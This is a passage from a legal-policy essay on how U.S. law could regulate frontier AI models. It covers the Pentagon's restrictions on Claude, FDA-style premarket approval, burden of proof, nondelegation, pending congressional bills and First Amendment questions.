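For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. The agencies covered by Lin's ruling cannot carry out the president's ban.

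### What an AI safety agency can learn

Much of the weakness in the Pentagon's case in California came from its timing. If a Commerce secretary announced on social media that a model was too dangerous to release and then asked staff for a supporting memorandum, the developer could make the same argument about pretext. Officials may have a view before the analysis starts, but the analysis should have a real chance of changing it. The department should finish its written findings before anyone announces a decision, and the official named in the rules should sign them.

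The department should also record each milder measure it considered and why that measure would not work. One paragraph explaining why ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with subcontractors would have helped the Pentagon, though it would not have fixed the problem with the definition.

Each finding should follow the words of the statute. Michael quoted § 3252, but he argued that restrictive contract terms were enough to meet the definition and never showed that an adversary might commit sabotage. Staff can avoid such gaps by listing every element of the legal test alongside the evidence for it. Michael would have had almost no evidence to list for "adversary". Staff should also check their technical claims with the developer first. One question to Anthropic's engineers could have removed the main error from Michael's memorandum.

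The Commerce Department should not expect the deference that the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon. That court was reviewing a military decision about the military's own systems during a conflict, whereas the example rule would restrict what private companies may sell to private customers. The department could cite the ruling to argue that the government need not wait for an AI model to fail before acting. Developers would answer with Lin's point that every large model is hard to predict. To overcome that argument, the department would need comparative testing, which the June order lacked.

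## Writing a statute that puts the burden on developers

Under the laws described so far, the government usually has to show that a model is dangerous before restricting it. Congress could instead require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. This system, known as premarket approval, already applies to new medicines, which nobody may sell until the maker has shown an agency that they meet a legal standard. If an agency refused to approve a frontier model, the developer could still sue, but the judge would ask only whether the refusal was reasonable, and missing evidence would count against the developer.

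### How the FDA refused e-cigarettes without proving harm

The FDA extended its 2009 power over tobacco to e-cigarettes in 2016. It must refuse a new product if there is "a lack of a showing" that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs how many smokers are likely to switch to the product against how many nonsmokers, especially teenagers, are likely to take it up.

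*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) involved two small companies that applied in 2020 to sell sweet-flavored e-cigarette liquids. The FDA already had evidence that sweet flavors attract young people, and adults who wanted to quit cigarettes could use tobacco-flavored products. It therefore looked for evidence that sweet flavors were better than tobacco flavor at helping adults switch. The companies relied mainly on existing research about e-cigarettes, and the FDA refused their applications in 2021.

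The full Fifth Circuit ruled 10–6 against the agency, accusing it of a "surprise switcheroo" over the evidence it wanted. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside, finding that the agency had made no such change.

The FDA won this point without showing that the peachy strawberry liquid had harmed any teenagers. If the statute had required the agency to prove that these liquids did more harm than good, it would have needed its own studies of them, and by then it had received applications for millions of products.

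An applicant can still win if the agency treats it unfairly. The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be critical, then didn't read the plans, to save time. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether that mistake mattered. If the Commerce Department told developers to describe their safeguards in detail and then ignored the descriptions, it would risk losing a similar challenge.

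### The default rule and who wins a tie

Section 556(d) of the APA puts the burden of proof in formal hearings on the proponent of a rule or order, unless another statute provides otherwise. A license counts as an order under the APA, so a developer applying for one is already the proponent. The department is the proponent if it wants to ban a model that is on sale.

An agency needs a statute from Congress to change this default. The Labor Department used to award benefits to sick miners and injured dock workers when the evidence on each side was equally strong. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down that practice because, under section 556(d), the party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

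Section 556(d) doesn't apply to informal proceedings, which agencies use for most licenses. Congress should still assign the burden of proof in the statute, because judges may otherwise infer that the agency has to prove the danger, as they did when they required OSHA to find a significant risk from benzene.

Regulation can be slow when the government bears the burden of proof, as it does for dietary supplements. A 1994 law lets companies sell most supplements without approval and makes the government prove every element of its case against a supplement it considers dangerous. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a weight-loss stimulant, in 1997. It banned ephedra supplements in 2004, with a record of 133,000 pages, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2006. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a seven-year proceeding ended.

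### The drafting choices

| Choice | What Congress could write | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of power | Nobody may release a covered model without the department's approval | *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine |
| Risk standard | A defined kind of harm, with a minimum severity and likelihood | Limits on delegation, and disputes over "significant" risk |
| Findings by Congress | Evidence that checks after release would come too late | First Amendment challenges |
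| Burden of proof | The department must refuse if the developer has not made its case | Section 556(d) and the benzene ruling |
| Standard of review | Arbitrary-and-capricious review in one named court | Stricter review of the kind that defeated the asbestos ban |
| Deadlines | A fixed time for each decision, and a stated result if the department misses it | Delay, and the rules on licensing speech |
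| Interim orders | A short suspension with written reasons and a prompt hearing | Due process, and disputes over "good cause" |
| Secret evidence | A summary for the developer and the full evidence for the judge | Due process and the duty to disclose technical studies |

An express grant of authority provides the clear authorization that the example rule lacks. The statute should state whether "release" covers online access, publishing weights and internal use by the developer. If Congress wants the department to settle such details, it should expressly delegate them, because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

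Congress could split the burden between the department and developers. The department would first have to show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through growing a pathogen. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. A harmless model would never reach the second step, but inconclusive capability tests would again favor release.

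Congress can also name one court to hear every case, which would prevent challengers from choosing where to sue. In a companion case to *Wages and White Lion*, the Supreme Court let retailers challenge the FDA's refusals, so a manufacturer based elsewhere could sue in the Fifth Circuit by joining with a Texas retailer.

### How much Congress can leave to the agency

A statute can clearly authorize an agency to act and still give it too much power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its legislative power, so it must give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935.

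In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the nondelegation doctrine to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Phone companies pay for the fund, and the FCC sets their contributions. The challengers objected that Congress had not capped the amount. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because Congress had set out the policy the FCC must pursue and the limits of its power. The FCC must raise an amount "sufficient" for the services Congress described, so it may not collect too much or too little.

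A statute telling the Commerce Department to refuse models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would very probably pass this test. A statute telling it to license AI "in the public interest" might also pass, since the Court has upheld that standard for broadcasting. But Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research* and want stricter limits on delegation, so Congress would be wise to define the harm and list what the department may consider.

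The case also bears on private testers. The FCC relied on a nonprofit company to estimate how much money the fund would need, and the majority accepted this because the company only advised and the FCC made the decision. An AI law could likewise let a private organization test models and recommend a refusal. If the organization could block a release without the department's review, developers would have a serious constitutional argument.

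### Clocks and secrets

Under the 1938 drug law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

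Some AI proposals would bring back something like the 1938 clock. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish in time. But a deadline does little for developers if the agency can miss it without consequence. The tobacco statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide, and the agency took about a year to decide the applications in *Wages and White Lion*. A better compromise would let the Commerce Department extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, and then make it defend any further delay in court.

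Congress could model its rules for classified evidence on the law for designating foreign terrorist organizations, which lets the government show such evidence to the judge alone. The D.C. Circuit held in 2010 that an organization must still have a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the State Department makes a final decision. An AI statute could also let lawyers with security clearances examine the classified evidence on the developer's behalf. They couldn't discuss the details with the company's engineers, so they might miss a technical mistake like the one in the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic.

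### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three major frontier AI bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act separately because its lead Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill.

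| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Senator Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Status | In House committees | Not enacted | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Main control | Company safety frameworks, outside reviews, emergency orders | Evaluations and a blocking power, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and a blocking power |
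| Who tests or reviews | Licensed private organizations | Private organizations | Private organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Likely burden | On the government | Mostly on the government | On the developer | Shared |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on several subjects | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill comes closest to premarket approval. Because the bill relies on independent verification organizations, it matters under *Consumers' Research* that the department itself decides whether to approve a model.

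The SAFE AI Act draft divides the burden between developers and the government. Developers would have to meet government standards, which is a form of burden reversal. But the Commerce Secretary would block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, which seems to require a finding the Secretary must support. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy argued that companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, which Hashim notes could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Congress should say what danger these limits are meant to prevent, because the power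 to set an industry's pace is the kind that worries the *Consumers' Research* dissenters.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for leaving detailed assessments to licensed specialists and letting the Commerce Department intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

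The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Help that is publicly available elsewhere doesn't count.

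"Imminent catastrophic risk" is defined only as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster itself could be years away. Developers would argue that "imminent" refers to the disaster, and under *Loper Bright* a judge would have to choose between the two readings. Adding a sentence to the definition that specifies whether the risk or the disaster must be imminent would settle the question.

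Two of the thresholds are also weak. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets officials raise that number but not lower it, even though developers keep getting the same abilities from less computation. Outside organizations would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that spent $30 billion before selling anything would not be assessed, though the emergency power would still apply to it.

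The emergency procedure works as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
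3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which applies arbitrary-and-capricious review.

This puts the burden on the government, but the developer argues its case before the Secretary who issued the order, or a hearing officer the Secretary picked. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except to hear constitutional challenges to the statute or the Secretary's authority. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever defending the evidence in court. The June 2026 restrictions on Claude lasted 18 days, well within that limit. However, the bill forbids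 a second provisional order on the same facts and requires a report to Congress within three days.

The duty to hand over everything has no exception for classified tests, so the Secretary might have to choose between disclosing such a test and not using it.

The text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to bypass the safeguards with another export letter, although Commerce could reply that its June letter was based on foreign military intelligence, a different ground. If the new procedure proves too narrow, such a clause can also leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writing that a leaked draft from Anthropic would arguably make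 it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

A burden of proof is only as demanding as the standard the developer has to meet. If a company need only show that it followed its own safety framework, it can write one that is easy to follow. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet that request. The July text sets minimum requirements for frameworks, but it counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensing decisions would then involve all the difficulties of valuing rare disasters, and a developer could use the promise of new cancer drugs to justify a great deal of danger.

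### If releasing a model is speech

Congress can't put a burden on developers that the Constitution puts on the government. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the licensing system had too few safeguards. The Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly.

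If those rules applied to frontier models, a statute that refused approval whenever tests were inconclusive would probably be unconstitutional. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day period without a judge would also be hard to defend, even though the Act puts the burden on the Secretary.

The government could answer that a model is a tool and that approval depends on what the tool can do. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for a park permit system that ignored what people planned to say. But the tests in the example rule examine a model's output about weapons, which looks more like a judgment about content. The government could also point out that the Court in *Freedman* worried about exhibitors who would give up rather than sue over one film. In 1990 three justices reasoned that a city does not have to go to court itself when a business's whole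 livelihood depends on a license, because the business will sue. A developer with billions of dollars at stake fits that description better than a cinema owner does.

Even if a court treated the system as neutral about content, the government would have to show that it addresses a real danger and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Findings by Congress help the government show this. In January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, it gave substantial weight to the political branches' judgment about national security. Hearings on specific problems, such as why nobody can recall model weights once they are published, would help much more than general statements that AI is dangerous.

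Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about approval systems. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture can be expressive while its elevator shafts are functional. They think a model's answers are protected as the amplified speech of its user, though the model itself has no speech rights. They say approval would be an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing step that courts allow with proper procedures. They think classifying AI research would be much harder to defend,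 because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher's separation of a model's weights from its answers is the weakest part of this argument. Blocking a release also blocks every answer the model would have given, and they regard listeners' rights as perhaps the most compelling reason to protect those answers. A court could accept that weights are not speech and still treat the ban as a burden on speech, much as it might treat a ban on printing presses.

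They also rely on *Bernstein*, a case about export licenses for encryption software, while conceding that it doesn't bind other courts. The 1999 Ninth Circuit panel opinion dealt mainly with source code that people can read, so it is weak support for a conclusion about model weights. The panel also ruled against the government because the licensing system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards, which makes the case more useful as a warning about badly drafted licensing than as a precedent for licensing. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

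Mark and Scher also call the due process risk negligible, but in August 2026 Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly on due process grounds. They discuss the risk under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, rather than the Fifth, which binds federal agencies. Their warning that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI is more persuasive.

Congress could hedge by writing a backup procedure into the statute. If a court held that *Freedman* applies, the department would have to go to court within, say, 14 days of a refusal and prove the danger itself. The developer would still bear the burden of proof in the department's own proceedings, but an inconclusive test would no longer be enough to hold a model back for long.

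### The case against reversing the burden

The most basic objection is that nobody may be able to prove a frontier model safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer might try with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write safety cases, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues favor the method but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

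One of the paper's illustrations treats a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. Experience alone could not show that a model meets this standard, because a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The developer would have to argue indirectly, for example by showing that the model fails at steps an attacker could not avoid.

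That argument works for models with limited abilities. Once a model can do those steps, the developer has to rely on its safeguards, and even Fable's long pre-release testing missed a narrow way around them. Supporters of approval reply that the FDA doesn't demand absolute safety from drugs either, and that Congress can ask for good evidence about specified dangers. That reply is fair if a careful developer can meet the standard. If no developer could, the statute would be a ban, and Congress ought to debate it as one.

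Requiring approval also favors companies that can afford to seek it. When the Supreme Court decided *Wages and White Lion*, the FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarette products, all from brands owned by large tobacco companies. Unauthorized disposable products, mostly from China, sold widely anyway. Under an AI approval law, small developers might likewise struggle with the paperwork while Americans download foreign models whose makers never applied.

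The first effect should be milder for frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it. Congress could also exempt smaller models or have the government do the testing at its own expense. Downloads are harder to deal with. The department could act against American companies that host or sell an unapproved model, but it could do little about copies already on people's computers.

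After the events of 2026, the most worrying objection is that officials could play favorites. Every application has some gap in its evidence, so officials who dislike a company can nearly always find a reason to refuse its application, and a judge who asks only whether the refusal was reasonable may not notice the bias. If the statute instead made the government prove danger, the same officials would at least have to produce evidence against the model.

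Supporters reply that officials can already punish a company informally, and that a formal refusal leaves reasons a judge can read. This is true, but people can detect favoritism from written reasons only if they can compare them with the department's other decisions. Congress could require the department to give every developer the same tests, publish each approval and refusal with the main test results, and explain any refusal of a model that did no worse than one it had approved. A developer in Anthropic's position could then show a judge how its rivals had scored.
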